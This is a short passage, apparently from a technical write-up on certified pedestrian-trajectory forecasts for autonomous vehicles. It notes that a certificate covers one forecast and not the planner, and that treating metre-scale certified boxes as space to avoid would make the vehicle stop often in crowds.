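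Finally, each certificate covers one forecast but not the planner. A planner could treat the certified box as space to avoid, and the proof would then limit what the ego vehicle does. With the pedestrian boxes above, the planner would have to allow for someone being almost anywhere within a metre or so of the predicted position, so in a crowd the vehicle would stop very often.
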